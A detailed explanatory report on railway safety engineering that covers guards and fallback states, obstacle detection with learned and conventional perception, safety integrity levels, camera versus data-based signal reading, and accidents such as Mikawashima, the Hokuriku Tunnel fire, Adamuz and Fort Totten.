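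Now suppose the railway installs an obstacle detector with a distinguishability of 0.9, and the guard refuses full speed on 1 per cent of occasions when the line is clear. Unsafe admission is then at least 1 − 0.9 − 0.01 = 0.09, so when a tree is on the line, the guard will permit full speed at least 9 per cent of the time. The next table gives the minimum unsafe admission for other values.

| Distinguishability | Lowest unsafe admission if the guard refuses 1% of the time on a clear line | Lowest if it refuses 5% of the time |
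|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 49% | 45% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 5% |
| 0.98 | 1% | 0% |

A real guard may do worse than these figures. The figures for missed trees apply only when a tree is on the line, so collisions will be rare if trees rarely fall. Needless refusals, however, affect ordinary traffic. If each detector needlessly refuses 1 per cent of the time, a train that passes a hundred of them will meet one needless refusal per journey on average. Both error rates can be as low as one in 10,000 only if distinguishability is at least 0.9998.

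Taking more readings can help if each one carries some information about the tree. For a common type of noisy measurement, Wan and colleagues show that the upper limit on distinguishability grows with the square root of the number of readings, so taking four times as many doubles the limit. This assumes that the noise in each reading is independent. When low sun shines on a camera's lens, the glare affects every image, so a hundred images may be little better than one.

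### Ways around the limit

The guard cannot determine from its readings, while the train is running, whether the train can safely pass places where trees grow. A railway may still be able to run safely past them despite this limit, and Wan and colleagues identify three alternatives.

Engineers can remove the danger by design. If they cut down every tree tall enough to reach the line, or keep people off the track with fences and platform doors, the guard no longer has to tell the two situations apart. The safety argument then depends on maintaining the fences and cutting back new growth.

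A guard could also permit only actions that are safe in both situations. With a driver watching the line, the train could run slowly enough to stop within the distance the driver can see. If the driver can see 100 metres ahead, and the train decelerates at 0.7 m/s² after a delay of five seconds, its speed must stay below about 32 km/h. Slow running works because the train can still stop when it is close enough for the driver to see whether there is a tree. A guard that had only the track circuit could never detect a tree, so no useful speed would be safe in both situations.

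Bansal and colleagues build on a guard, called Perception Simplex, that applies the same principle to cars. It uses a laser scanner and a conventional algorithm that contains no trained model. The algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. To take invented values, let k be 0.01 and b be 0.2 metres. The guard is then sure to detect an obstacle 1.2 metres high from 100 metres away, but one half a metre high only from 30 metres. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² would have to stay below about 68 km/h to stop for the smaller obstacle, even if it began braking at once. Like automatic emergency braking, this guard has a narrow task. It can establish only that something is there, and not what it is.

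The newer design also lets the guard use lane positions computed by learned software. Bansal and colleagues derive conditions under which they consider this safe. Wan and colleagues set a stricter standard that requires the permitted actions to remain safe whatever lane positions the software outputs.

If no action the policy could propose is safe in both situations, only the fallback remains. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that operators may instead choose to accept a small risk, which their strict analysis does not cover. A railway accepts such a risk when it runs trains at full speed on a line where a tree could have fallen since the last train passed.

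### When there is a safe state to fall back to

A fallback has to leave the vehicle in a state where it can safely remain. Hobbs and colleagues mention that a ground vehicle can stop in a safe place, an aeroplane can circle and a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit. Whether any of these is safe depends on the danger and on what else is moving nearby.

A train on open track can usually stop safely because the interlocking keeps other trains out of its section. Nakao, in *Multiple train collision at Mikawashima*, describes a 1962 accident in Tokyo in which passengers left that protection. A freight train missed a red signal and derailed, and a passenger train ran into it. These first accidents injured only 25 people. Passengers then opened the doors with the emergency handles and walked along the neighbouring line, where nobody had stopped traffic. Almost six minutes after that collision, another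 train ran into the people on the track and then into the wreck. In all, 160 people died. Japanese National Railways afterwards installed automatic train stops on all its lines and told its staff to stop trains as soon as any accident happened.

Ten years later, the new policy made a fire worse. In November 1972 a dining car caught fire on a night express in the Hokuriku Tunnel, which is almost 14 kilometres long. Nakao's *Train Fire in Hokuriku Tunnel* records that the operations manual required an emergency stop whatever the length of the tunnel. The crew stopped the train about three minutes after passengers reported the fire, more than eight kilometres from the exit ahead. They failed to put the fire out, and the power failed while they were trying to uncouple the burning carriage, which stranded the train. Smoke killed 30 people, and 714 were injured. In 1969 the driver of another burning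 express had driven it out of the same tunnel, and nobody had died.

The railway changed the manual to require trains to leave the tunnel. *Research on Prevention of Train Fire* (Takita, 1977) reached the same conclusion from many fire tests. BBT, the company building the Brenner Base Tunnel under the Alps, plans for a train in trouble to leave the tunnel or stop at an emergency station inside it.

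Keeping a train moving is harder to guarantee than stopping it. Fail-safe circuits apply the brakes when they lose current, so a fire that burned through one of their wires could stop the train in a tunnel. Engineers have to design the train to keep running while part of it burns. The European standard EN 50553 (SIST, 2012) sets requirements for this. Staff also need a plan in case the train stops anyway. Mass Transit's *Sapporo*, a report on a later fire in Hokkaido, found that Japanese railway companies all urged drivers not to stop in tunnels but gave no clear instructions for a train that had already stopped in one.

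Whether to stop or drive on also depends on information that ordinary train protection does not use, such as whether the train is on fire and how far away the exit is. At present, the driver often decides. Under BSI's *Railway applications: Passenger alarm system*, a passenger's alarm alerts the driver, who may keep the train moving to a safe place. The train stops automatically if it is at a platform or if the driver does not respond. If a railway removed the driver but kept this rule, an alarm in a tunnel would always stop the train there. To avoid this, the railway would have to give the decision to control centre staff or to a guard that has the tunnel locations.

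An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, and it can circle only while it has fuel, so its fallback has to include a way to land. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish recovery controllers, which deal with an emergency and then hand back control, from reversionary controllers, which take over the rest of the task. The simpler controller on the Boeing 777 is closer to a reversionary controller, because it can keep flying the aircraft. Engineers have to verify much more for such a fallback than for an emergency brake.

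A car can stop within seconds, but it is not safe to stay stopped in a motorway lane, because no interlocking keeps other vehicles out of the space behind the car. Perception Simplex can only command a full stop. Pulling over onto the hard shoulder would be safer, but the car may have to cross other lanes to get there. The fallback would have to locate the other vehicles and predict their movements, which would require the same kind of learned perception that made the guard necessary.

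## Dangers on the line that signalling does not sense

A valid movement authority rules out other trains and misset points, and train protection prevents excess speed. But most other things that can be on the track do not affect the signalling, just as the fallen tree did not affect the track circuit.

| Danger | Does a valid movement authority exclude it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Another train | Yes | Track circuits, axle counters or position reports locate it |
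| Points in the wrong position | Yes | Contacts at the points report how they lie |
| Excess speed | Yes, with train protection | The train receives the limits and measures its own speed |
| Broken rail | Sometimes | A break may interrupt a track circuit, but an axle counter cannot detect it |
| Person, animal or tree on the track | No | None of these normally connects the rails or registers as an axle |
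| Vehicle on a level crossing | Usually not | Only some crossings have a detector linked to the signals |
| Landslide | Usually not | Only some slopes have a detector linked to the signals |
| Load that has shifted on a wagon | No | The wagon's wheels register as usual |

A railway can sometimes add a simple sensor for one of these dangers. For instance, some railways string wires along unstable slopes, and rocks that break a wire turn the signals red. The wires are a non-learned channel, but they work only where engineers know where the rocks will fall, which makes the approach hard to apply to trees that could fall almost anywhere along a wooded line.

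### Deaths by type

Eurostat's *Railway safety statistics in the EU* (2025), based on data from ERA, lists 750 deaths in railway accidents in the European Union in 2024.

| Victims | Deaths in 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised people on the railway | 492 | 65.6% |
| Level-crossing users | 191 | 25.5% |
| Passengers | 16 | 2.1% |
| Others, including railway workers | 51 | 6.8% |

Level-crossing accidents and moving trains striking people caused 98 per cent of the deaths. All other accidents, including collisions, derailments and fires, caused about 15 deaths. Eurostat counts suicides separately, and there were 2,357. The head of ERA, introducing the agency's latest safety report, puts deaths among railway workers at nearly 30 a year, and ERA (2026) calls for measurable targets to reduce them.

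Few passengers die partly because signalling and train protection prevent most collisions and derailments, so the low number of deaths does not mean the danger is minor. A single accident can account for most of a year's deaths. In 2013, 79 of the 97 passengers who died in the EU were on one train, which took a curve near Santiago de Compostela too fast. In 2023, 49 of the 54 who died were killed in a head-on collision at Tempi in Greece.

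The table also doesn't show how many people would die if railways removed drivers. Almost all the trains in these accidents had a driver, who in many cases could not have stopped in time. A train running at 120 km/h that decelerates at 0.7 m/s² after a five-second delay needs about 960 metres to stop, so no driver or detector could stop it in time for somebody who steps onto the track 200 metres ahead. But the statistics leave out the accidents that drivers prevented by noticing something and braking or sounding the horn. A railway would need to know how many accidents drivers prevent to say how good a replacement for them has to be.

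### A broken rail that still carried current

Signalling may only partly cover a danger, and people may not realise this until an accident. In January 2026 a train derailed on a high-speed line near Adamuz in southern Spain, and 46 people died in the derailment and the collision that followed. El Español's *La AITAT cree que el choque de Adamuz fue por una rotura* (2026) reports that Spain's accident investigators believe a rail had broken cleanly, possibly about 22 hours before the derailment.

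The line had track circuits. A broken rail usually interrupts their current, but this break did not interrupt it completely. According to The Olive Press (2026), the voltage on the track fell from about 2 volts to 1.5 and stayed there until the crash, but the system raised an alert only below 0.78 volts. Ara's *The Adamuz track broke 22 hours before the accident* reports that Adif, the company that manages the track, puts the threshold for an occupied section at 1 volt. The voltage stayed above both thresholds, so the section registered as clear and the signalling kept admitting trains to it.

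Adif argues in its defence that the equipment exists to locate trains, not to find broken rails, and that a fall in voltage does not necessarily mean a break. The second point is somewhat persuasive. Wet ballast can also lower the voltage by letting current leak between the rails, so a threshold of 1.6 volts would probably have stopped trains on sound track in bad weather. According to a police report cited by Euronews (2026), the system had recorded a change consistent with a break but had no automatic alarm for it, because such an alarm would have been unreliable.

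However, a voltage that falls by a quarter and stays down for 22 hours is much stronger evidence than a single low reading, and an alarm could have prompted an inspection or a temporary speed limit without turning a signal red. The readings were in a maintenance system, but nobody reviewed them in time. According to the investigators, detecting the break would "in all probability" have prevented the derailment (Sáiz-Pardo, 2026, *Adamuz accident investigators warn of risk of another tragedy*).

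Diario de Navarra's *Adif sabía que había riesgo "catastrófico"* (2026) adds that Adif received a written warning in 2024 about undetected breaks, and that the Spanish transport ministry now acknowledges that only 41 per cent of rail breaks are detected. A safety case that listed "broken rail" as a danger covered by track circuits would have been wrong for most breaks. Designers of a guard have to measure its coverage as the share of real events it detects, rather than infer it from how the sensor is supposed to work.

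### Keeping people and objects out

Driverless metros need few obstacle sensors because their builders keep obstacles off the track. The lines run in tunnels, on viaducts or behind fences and have no level crossings. Many stations have platform doors that open only when a train has stopped at the platform. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, point out that such closed systems have existed for decades and that their designers can neglect unexpected obstacles. On these lines the movement authority is nearly sufficient, because the dangers it leaves out seldom arise.

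Most main lines cannot copy this. They are much longer and have level crossings. Trains with doors in different places use the same platform, so fixed platform doors would not line up with all of them. Fences deter trespassers but do not stop nearby trees from falling on the track. Rio Tinto has run driverless trains on an open line, its ore railway in Western Australia, since 2018, but it helps that hardly anybody lives nearby.

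### What remains after train protection

Under European safety rules, engineers can justify a new system by comparing it with a similar one already in service. In their study of automatic driving on main lines, Foreste and colleagues considered driverless metros as the comparison but found the operating conditions too different. They could use an existing standard for two dangers, excess speed and passing the end of a movement authority, because ETCS controls both completely if its input data are correct. Most of the other standards they consulted are written for trains with a driver.

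They therefore estimated most of the risks themselves. Their study covers three pieces of software: the driving module, a processing module that responds to incidents in place of the driver and attendant, and a repository that supplies data about the route and the train. The method had five steps.

1. They took each output of each function and considered what would happen if it was missing, wrong, early or late, or came when it should not.
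2. They traced the failure to the accident it could cause.
3. They set a starting limit according to the severity of that accident. A failure that could directly kill many people may happen at most once in a billion hours, and one that could kill very few people at most once in ten million.
4. They relaxed the limit if a barrier outside the three modules made the accident less likely or less severe. The barrier could be technical, human or physical. For example, a train with its brakes released rolls away only if the track slopes.
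5. They read the required safety integrity level from the limit that remained.

If the driving module applies power while the doors are open, that error alone could kill somebody, but the train's control computer cuts the power unless every door is closed and locked. Foreste and colleagues count this as a barrier and allow the driving module to fail more often.

The results show how unevenly the existing barriers cover the driver's work:

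| What could go wrong | Function that would have failed | Permitted failures per hour | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driving module calculates too high a maximum speed | Determining maximum speed | No limit needed | None |
| The doors open where there is no platform | Opening the doors | 10⁻⁹ | SIL 4 |
| The train moves while passengers are boarding | Controlling power and brakes | 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 |
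| Nothing reacts to a person caught in a door | Monitoring doors and the platform gap | 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 |
| The train gives no warning to people on the track | Sounding the horn | 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 |
| Nothing reacts to a fire on board | Monitoring the fire alarm | 10⁻⁵ | Basic Integrity |

ETCS makes the driving module's error harmless in the first row but not in the second, because a train can stop well within its movement authority with half its doors beyond the end of the platform. The train's control computer prevents the doors from opening at speed, but that does not help once the train has stopped. Foreste and colleagues propose that train protection should also check alignment with the platform, but they list this among the barriers that do not yet exist.

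Seven of the driving module's fourteen functions need a level above Basic Integrity. The study suggests three ways to stay at Basic Integrity: document existing barriers that the analysis may have missed, add new ones on the train, or have the processing module supervise the driving module's dangerous outputs. The third would give the driving module a safeguard for the dangers that ETCS does not cover.

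### Whether the barriers are independent

All these figures depend on Foreste and colleagues' stated assumption that the barriers are fully independent of the three modules. A railway that uses their results has to ensure that its barriers meet this condition.

On a train with a driver, the driver enters train data into ETCS. On a driverless train, the repository acquires this data for the driving software. If the repository also supplied ETCS, one wrong value could affect both the driving software and the system meant to protect against its errors. The study suggests that train protection compare the values with another source, but this check, too, is only a proposal.

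If there is a fire in a tunnel, the train has to keep moving. ETCS can only stop a train, so it cannot protect against a driving module that fails at that moment. The study leaves open whether the driving module should then become safety-relevant or whether the processing module should take over the power commands.

The analysis also leaves out deliberate attacks and remote driving. Because it starts from the functions in the specification, it can miss dangers that come from how a railway uses the train rather than from the failure of a listed function. It recommends a second analysis that starts from operations. Perception is outside its scope, so it does not specify how reliably a driverless train must detect a person on the track.

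### Fixed rules acting on learned perception

Gleirscher and colleagues address that question for freight trains. They build on their group's earlier design, which separates a driverless train's functions by whether an error could cause an accident.

The design centres on a conventional protection program developed to SIL 4. This program receives the movement authority, the speed limits and the train's position, and it alone determines when to intervene with the brakes. Automatic driving works within its limits, as under ETCS. The design also allows learned software in perception, where it detects obstacles, reads signals on lines without radio signalling, refines the train's position and monitors passengers at the doors.

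When the obstacle detector reports something ahead, the protection program follows fixed rules. If the obstacle is far away, the program slows the train with the ordinary brakes in case the track clears, and stops it if the obstacle stays. If the obstacle is too close for the ordinary brakes to stop the train in time, the program applies the emergency brake. Engineers can verify these rules with the methods they already use for train protection.

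The separation keeps learned software out of decisions, but the obstacle detector is still safety-critical. If the detector reports a clear track when a car is standing on it, the protection program will do nothing, which is the correct response to that report. Protection against such collisions therefore depends on how often the detector misses an obstacle.

### Six channels for one obstacle

Gleirscher and colleagues set a target of at most one dangerous miss in ten million hours, the highest rate SIL 3 allows. They justify this target on the grounds that a freight train collision puts few people at risk. A single camera channel falls far short of it. Published results suggested that neural networks and conventional image processing both missed at least 2 per cent of obstacles, and the worked example assumes 4 per cent.

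The design therefore combines six channels, two in each of three modules. Each module contains a neural network and a conventional image-processing program, with separate cameras, processors and power supplies. A module reports an obstacle if either of its channels detects one. The train brakes as soon as the three modules no longer agree that the track is clear, so a dangerous miss happens only if all six channels fail to detect the same obstacle.

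If the channels fail independently, the calculation is short:

1. Both channels of one module miss an obstacle with probability 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016.
2. All three modules miss it with probability 0.0016³, or about 4.1 × 10⁻⁹.
3. The train is assumed to meet an obstacle, or conditions that degrade its images, twice a day. The rate of dangerous misses is then (2/24) × 4.1 × 10⁻⁹, or about 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

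This is almost 300 times better than the target. For one module, the same formula gives about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour (the paper prints 6 × 10⁻⁵), far above the target, so the result depends entirely on multiplying the modules' figures together.

The calculated figure is fragile because the same obstacles can be hard for every channel to detect, an effect called covariance of difficulty. Suppose that 8 per cent of obstacles are hard to see, perhaps because they are small, dark or partly hidden, and that each channel misses half of those and none of the others. Each channel still misses 4 per cent of obstacles overall, but all six now miss the same obstacle with probability 0.08 × 0.5⁶ = 0.00125. The rate of dangerous misses is then about 10⁻⁴ per hour, which is 1,000 times the target and 300,000 times the calculated figure. To meet the target, no more than about one obstacle in 830,000 may be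 missed by all six channels.

Such a detector lacks the evidence needed for SIL 3, but it would still be worth having. In this example it catches 99.9 per cent of obstacles on a line where the signalling alone catches none.

Gleirscher and colleagues propose to test whether the two channels are independent by finding out which parts of each image led each channel to its answer. If one channel recognises a lorry by its wheels and the other by its radiator grille, they are using different evidence. A statistical test over many images would show whether the parts used by the two channels are related. If they were, the developers would retrain the network. The paper describes this test but reports no results.

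Even a successful test would not show how often the channels miss the same obstacle, which the calculation requires, because it compares the reasons for their answers. Two programs could use quite different features of a lorry and both fail at dusk, when neither feature is visible. A direct count of joint misses would be more convincing, but by the rule of three, supporting the target at 95 per cent confidence would take about 2.5 million representative obstacles with no joint misses.

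The paper acknowledges weather as a common cause of failure, since fog, snow or a sandstorm can spoil every camera image at once. Gleirscher and colleagues expect at least one channel to recognise this, because thick fog produces a series of identical images without shapes and snow produces something like random noise. The train would then make an emergency stop. This is plausible for severe weather, but light mist or low sun may leave an image that looks normal and no longer shows a person in grey clothing 900 metres away. The paper suggests adding radar or laser scanners, which would reduce the overlap between the channels' hard cases more than a fourth pair of cameras would.

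### Obstacles nobody thought of

A miss rate of 4 per cent also has to include misses on kinds of obstacle that were absent from the training images. Gleirscher and colleagues propose a way to search for these kinds, based on the coupon collector's problem, which is the problem of working out how many packets somebody has to buy to get every card in a set.

Testers first use the mathematics of the trained network to divide the images it accepts as obstacles into classes. They then draw obstacle images at random from a large database until they have hit every class, and repeat this many times. Enough draws should also produce an example of any further kind of obstacle that the network does not recognise. For a kind that makes up one image in 10,000, about 30,000 draws give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one example. If none turns up, the testers can say with the same confidence that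 any unrecognised kind is rarer than that.

However, this conclusion is about the database, and it applies to the railway only if each kind of obstacle appears in the images about as often as it does on the line. Testers cannot sample an image of a fallen drone or an escaped ostrich if nobody has photographed one on a track. Scenario testing has the same problem, but here testers can at least quantify what the database can show.

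The study is also limited to trains running at up to 120 km/h, because it had no reliable failure rates for camera-based detection at higher speeds. Results from cars are of little help, since a car's detector looks much less far ahead and does not have to identify which of several parallel tracks an obstacle is on. A needless stop is also a bigger problem on a railway, and in this design any one of six channels can cause one. If each channel gave a false alarm once a week, the train could brake needlessly almost every day.

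### What the standards say about machine learning

European railway standards allow engineers to use redundancy against random hardware faults. Gleirscher and colleagues note that EN 50129 does not extend this to design faults or the imperfect results of training, which the six channels are meant to overcome. For ordinary software, the standards deal with design faults by requiring a strict development process, and they assume that software developed to SIL 4 has no dangerous faults left. Engineers cannot assume this of a network known to miss one obstacle in 25.

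EN 50128, the software standard until 2023, offered no method for verifying functions learned from data. EN 50716 then replaced it, but the gap that *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* reports was still open in 2025. The German research project safe.trAIn, which began in 2022, aimed to develop a safety argument that an authority could accept for learned perception in driverless regional trains.

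Gleirscher and colleagues turn instead to ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products written mainly for road vehicles. It lets developers include the remaining errors of a trained network in their safety argument if they identify the dangers, describe the conditions in which the system will operate and give evidence for each stage from sensing to braking. But it sets no numerical limits corresponding to the safety integrity levels. A railway that used it would have to choose its own target for missed obstacles and persuade the safety authority that the target was strict enough.

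## Reading a signal by camera or receiving it as data

Signalling does not normally detect a fallen tree, so a driverless train has to look for one. But when a signal is red, the interlocking that turned it red already holds that information. The train can get it either from a neural network that interprets a camera image of the lamp or from trackside equipment that sends the interlocking's decision as data.

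### From the interlocking to the brake

On both routes, the interlocking decides whether the train may proceed and a conventional program on the train can apply the brakes. Errors can enter at each step:

| Step | Camera | Data |
|---|---|---|
| The interlocking decides | Its data do not match the track | The same |
| The decision leaves the trackside | The lamp has failed, or a branch hides it | A trackside computer calculates the wrong stopping point |
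| It travels to the train | Fog, low sun or dirt spoils the image | The message arrives late or not at all |
| The train interprets it | The network misses the signal or misreads it | A fault in the on-board program changes its meaning |
| The train applies it to its own position | The signal belongs to a neighbouring track | The train is further on than its equipment has measured |
| The train brakes | The brakes are weaker than the computer assumes | The same |

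Where several lines run side by side, a system that reads signals by camera must identify which track each signal applies to. Otherwise, it could correctly read a neighbouring track's green signal and pass its own red one. Ritika, Mittal and Rao (2017), in *Railway Track Specific Traffic Signal Selection Using Deep Learning*, developed a method for matching each signal in a locomotive's video to its track.

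The data route can also fail dangerously. *GeoShield* (2025), a study of faults and attacks in control systems, simulates a train that receives an incorrect movement authority from the control centre, follows it and does not brake.

The two methods differ most when no information arrives. A movement authority received as data ends at a stated point, so a train that receives nothing more has to stop there. A camera system that misses a signal produces no detection, which is also its correct output where there is no signal, so the train carries on unless it has another source of information.

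Cameras also give less notice than radio. According to *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation*, British drivers must be able to see a signal for four to eight seconds before passing it, which at 125 mph means 220 to 440 metres away. In a brief check at 400 metres, a detector based on a public railway dataset failed to find green signals, which filled only a few pixels. A purpose-built system might do better. But a train braking at 0.7 m/s² from that speed needs about 2,200 metres to stop, so it depends on a caution signal well before the red one. A camera would have to read both reliably, whereas a radio message can give the stopping point several kilometres ahead.

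### The case for cameras

Many lines have no digital signalling. *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (2023) reports that main lines, such as high-speed lines, already have signalling in the cab, but extending it to the whole network would cost too much. On secondary lines, drivers still read the lamps. In *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (2020), Picard, Chapdelaine and colleagues chose a camera for their signal reader to limit the cost and the changes to the track.

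Cameras could also bring automation sooner, because a railway could convert one train at a time without waiting for new trackside equipment. Driverless metros need communication equipment on the track as well as on the train, while autonomous trains are meant to run on existing track without modification (Boucault, Bahloul and colleagues, *Machine Learning Algorithm in Railway Safety Critical Applications*). The German project ARTE has developed and tested a system for converting existing trains, with signal and obstacle recognition. Adam, Hofstädter and colleagues (2025), who worked on the project, recommend it for secondary lines that are short of staff.

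### Why a camera reader is hard to prove safe

France's rail safety authority, EPSF, has considered what it would need before authorising such a reader. It presents its paper, *Artificial intelligence* (2023), as a first contribution to the debate and acknowledges that it has no expertise in machine learning. The paper explains that engineers can show conventional software is safe by checking that its rules are complete and correctly coded. A learned reader, however, can run exactly as its programmers intended and still give the wrong answer, because training sets the values that determine the answer.

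EPSF pictures all possible images of signals as points on a plane, with a boundary around those that show a clear line. The reader has to learn this boundary, and it can get it wrong for three reasons:

- The type of model may be unable to follow the true boundary.
- The training images may not represent everything the train will meet.
- Training may settle on values that are not the best the model could have reached.

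If a red signal falls on the wrong side of the learned boundary, the reader reports a clear line.

A misread red signal could kill many people, so the limit of one failure in a billion hours applies unless the railway can show that a looser limit would maintain the existing level of safety. For a train that passes twenty signals an hour, the strict limit allows one dangerous misreading in 20 billion signals. Boucault and colleagues, who work at EPSF, write that a formal demonstration of accuracy is "difficult to envisage" at present. They expect the argument to be partly statistical but do not say how many tests it would need.

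Any such evidence can also go out of date. EPSF's examples are an ageing camera, a windscreen of a different colour and a new design of signal gantry, none of which would affect a radio message. EPSF also wants investigators to be able to replay what the reader did before an accident and explain its answer. Developers would therefore have to stop the reader learning before it entered service, and the train would have to record its inputs.

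EPSF authorises the whole train, not just the signal reader, so a railway can include other safeguards in its safety argument. The German research project KI-LOK tested two such safeguards in a simulated shunting yard, where locomotives move wagons and other vehicles between tracks.

### Checking a detection against its own image

*Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (Roßbach and Leuschel, 2023) describes a safeguard called certified control, in which a conventional program checks the learned detector's output. The detector must give the checker, which has no camera of its own, a certificate containing the original image, the reported sign type and a box marking the sign's reported location.

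The project chose three signs that look alike. Each contains two half-circles, and only their angle distinguishes "stop" from the two signs that permit movement. The checker works in four steps.

1. It cuts out the part of the image inside the box, scales it to a standard size and converts it to grey.
2. It traces the outlines in this image and keeps those of a plausible size.
3. It looks for two outlines that do not overlap and that match in area and angle to within 20 per cent.
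4. It accepts the detection if their angle is within 18 degrees of the angle expected for the claimed sign: 0 degrees for "stop", and 45 or 90 for the others.

In *Certified control for train sign classification*, Roßbach and Leuschel (2025) tested the checker on 45,472 artificial images, made by pasting distorted pictures of signs onto views from a train. For the smallest of three detectors, the checker cut wrong detections from 17,440 to one, but it also rejected 7,661 of the 40,563 correct detections, nearly one in five.

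The checker uses a different computation from the detector but the same image, so it has no other view if glare has spoiled that image. It also cannot check a sign that the detector did not report. In *Prüfverfahren für KI-basierte Komponenten im Eisenbahnbetrieb*, the project's final report from Düsseldorf, Leuschel, Gruteser and Roßbach (2024) consider it unpromising to extend the method to other kinds of sign and object.

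### The shunting-yard experiment

The second safeguard was a map of signal locations. In *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control to Validate AI-Based Train Systems*, Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024) tested the map and the checker separately and together. Their detector was YOLOv8, an open-source object detector, which they had trained further on railway signs.

A formal model of the yard tracked the train, points and signals. At each step, the simulation picked a random video image that matched the train's position and the signals' state, and gave it to the detector. A conventional steering program used any detection to recalculate how far the train could go. Then either the train moved, with a probability of 75 per cent, or something in the yard changed, such as a signal. A run ended when a dangerous situation arose or the train could go no further.

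The map had two functions. It made the steering program ignore any detection in a place where no signal stood, and it stopped the train before a known signal if the detector had not found one there. Gruteser and colleagues ran each combination of safeguards 500 times:

| Safeguards | Safe runs | Distance travelled (units) | False detections passed on | Correct detections passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
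| None | 100% | 6.4 | 500 | None |
| Map | 82.8% | 247.8 | 20,611 | 9,155 |
| Checker | 63.2% | 221.2 | 0 | 2,335 |
| Map and checker | 63.0% | 216.8 | 0 | 2,094 |
| Map, with checker for "proceed" signals only | 80.4% | 247.0 | 20,993 | 8,929 |

With neither safeguard, the train was always safe because it hardly moved. The detector often reported stop signals that did not exist, and each run ended at the first of these reports, before the train came within view of a real signal. This is why there were exactly 500 false detections.

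With the map, the train could move because it ignored these imaginary signals, about 41 per run, but 86 of the 500 runs still ended in danger. The checker also let the train move, because it rejected every false detection. But it rejected many correct ones too, and without a map the train could not detect that it had missed a signal, so the number of dangerous runs rose to 184.

One might expect the map to make up for the checker's mistakes, since it stops the train when a signal is missing. With both safeguards, however, 185 runs were dangerous. Gruteser and colleagues examined individual runs and found the following sequence:

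1. A signal shows "proceed". The detector reads it correctly, the checker accepts the reading, and the steering program allows the train to pass. The map's requirement is now met, because the detector has found a signal where one should be.
2. Before the train gets there, the signal changes back to "stop".
3. The detector reads the new signal correctly, but the checker rejects the reading.
4. The steering program receives no new information and keeps the earlier permission. The train runs past the stop signal.

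The checker had discarded a correct warning, and the map no longer offered any protection. The checker also had particular trouble confirming genuine stop signals in some scenes.

Exempting stop signals from the check raised the share of safe runs to 80.4 per cent (last row of the table), close enough to the map's 82.8 per cent that chance could explain the difference. If the checker wrongly rejects "proceed", the train stops unnecessarily, but if it wrongly rejects "stop", the train may keep going. A checker like this should therefore be able to withdraw a permission but not a restriction. Without the map, the exemption brought back the original problem, and the train stopped after 6.1 units.

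The exempted checker did no clear harm, but it made the train no safer than the map alone did. If many of the map's 86 dangerous runs had come from a stop signal misread as "proceed", the checker should have prevented them. More probably, the detector missed signals that had changed back to "stop". Gruteser and colleagues also name missed signals as a likely cause. The steering program could handle both kinds of omission by cancelling a permission unless new readings kept confirming it, as the modules in British Rail's interlocking turn their signals red when messages stop arriving. The train would then make more needless stops.

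The percentages do not estimate how safe a commercial signal reader would be. Leuschel and colleagues explain that they did not try to make the detector as good as possible, because they needed it to make mistakes they could study. The images were also random samples, not a continuous journey. The 2025 paper repeated the checker's image test but not the simulated runs.

### Where a signal stands and what it shows

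The map contains static data, which change only when engineers alter the railway. What a signal shows is live data and can change within seconds. The two kinds of data catch different errors:

| Error by the camera reader | Map of signal positions | Live data from the interlocking |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a signal where there is none | Catches it | Catches it |
| Misses a signal completely | Catches it and stops the train | Catches it |
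| Reads "stop" as "proceed" | Cannot catch it | Catches it |
| Misses a change from "proceed" to "stop" | Did not catch it in KI-LOK | Catches it once the message arrives |
| Reads a neighbouring track's signal | Catches it only if the map and the measured positions are precise enough | Catches it if the message is for the right train |

A map entry does not show whether the lamp is red or green, just as a track circuit does not detect a fallen tree.

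Static data are still useful because people can check them. Picard and colleagues point out that it is easy to define a complete database of fixed objects, such as every signal in an area, but not a complete set of training images, because the number of possible images is usually infinite. However, the database has to come from an independent source. Ritika and colleagues used a learned detector to build a database of signal locations from locomotive video. If a railway did this without checking the result, a signal that the detector overlooked could also be missing from the database, leaving nothing to make the train stop for it.

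Train protection can act directly on live signal data, so a train that receives them doesn't need a camera reader to obey signals. Live data also reduce the work left for learned perception. The German project AutomatedTrain is equipping two prototype trains to run automatically, without passengers, to and from their parking tracks at up to 40 km/h. These movements currently depend on the driver's view of the line. According to Digitale Schiene Deutschland, the German rail digitalisation programme, the automated trains' obstacle detection will not have to prevent collisions with other trains, because the trains will run under full ETCS supervision.

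## When the outside information is wrong, missing, attacked or switched off

A train that receives its signals as live data depends on that data being right. Investigators have traced accidents and near misses to a sensor that failed to detect a train, data lost in a restart, a faulty backup computer, and protection that people had switched off. An attentive driver, or learned software watching the line ahead, could have caught some, but not all, of these failures.

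### A stationary train that read as clear track

On 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train under automatic control ran into a stationary train near Fort Totten station, killing nine people. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), the track circuit beneath the stationary train showed its section as clear.

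The Metro's track circuits use a coded signal, and the relay stays up for as long as the receiver detects the code. At Fort Totten, an amplifier in the transmitter had begun producing an unwanted oscillation, which reached the receiver through the metal rack that held them both instead of through the rails. The oscillation resembled the real code closely enough to hold the relay up even with a train in the section, which is a wrong-side failure.

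The trouble began five days earlier, when a crew replaced part of the circuit and raised the transmitter's power from 30 to 55 per cent, well within its design range. Over those five days, the circuit missed almost every train. In later tests, it detected trains properly at both 30 and 60 per cent power.

No collision happened sooner because trains had kept moving through the faulty section. The Metro sends each train its permitted speed through the track circuit that detects it, and a train that receives no speed has to stop. Trains entering the faulty section began to brake, coasted into the next section, and received a speed again there. On 22 June, an operator driving manually in heavy traffic entered at about 25 mph, although 45 mph was allowed. The fail-safe braking stopped that train entirely inside the faulty section, where the system could not detect it. The train behind, which had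 been told to stop, received a new command 39 seconds later to run at 55 mph.

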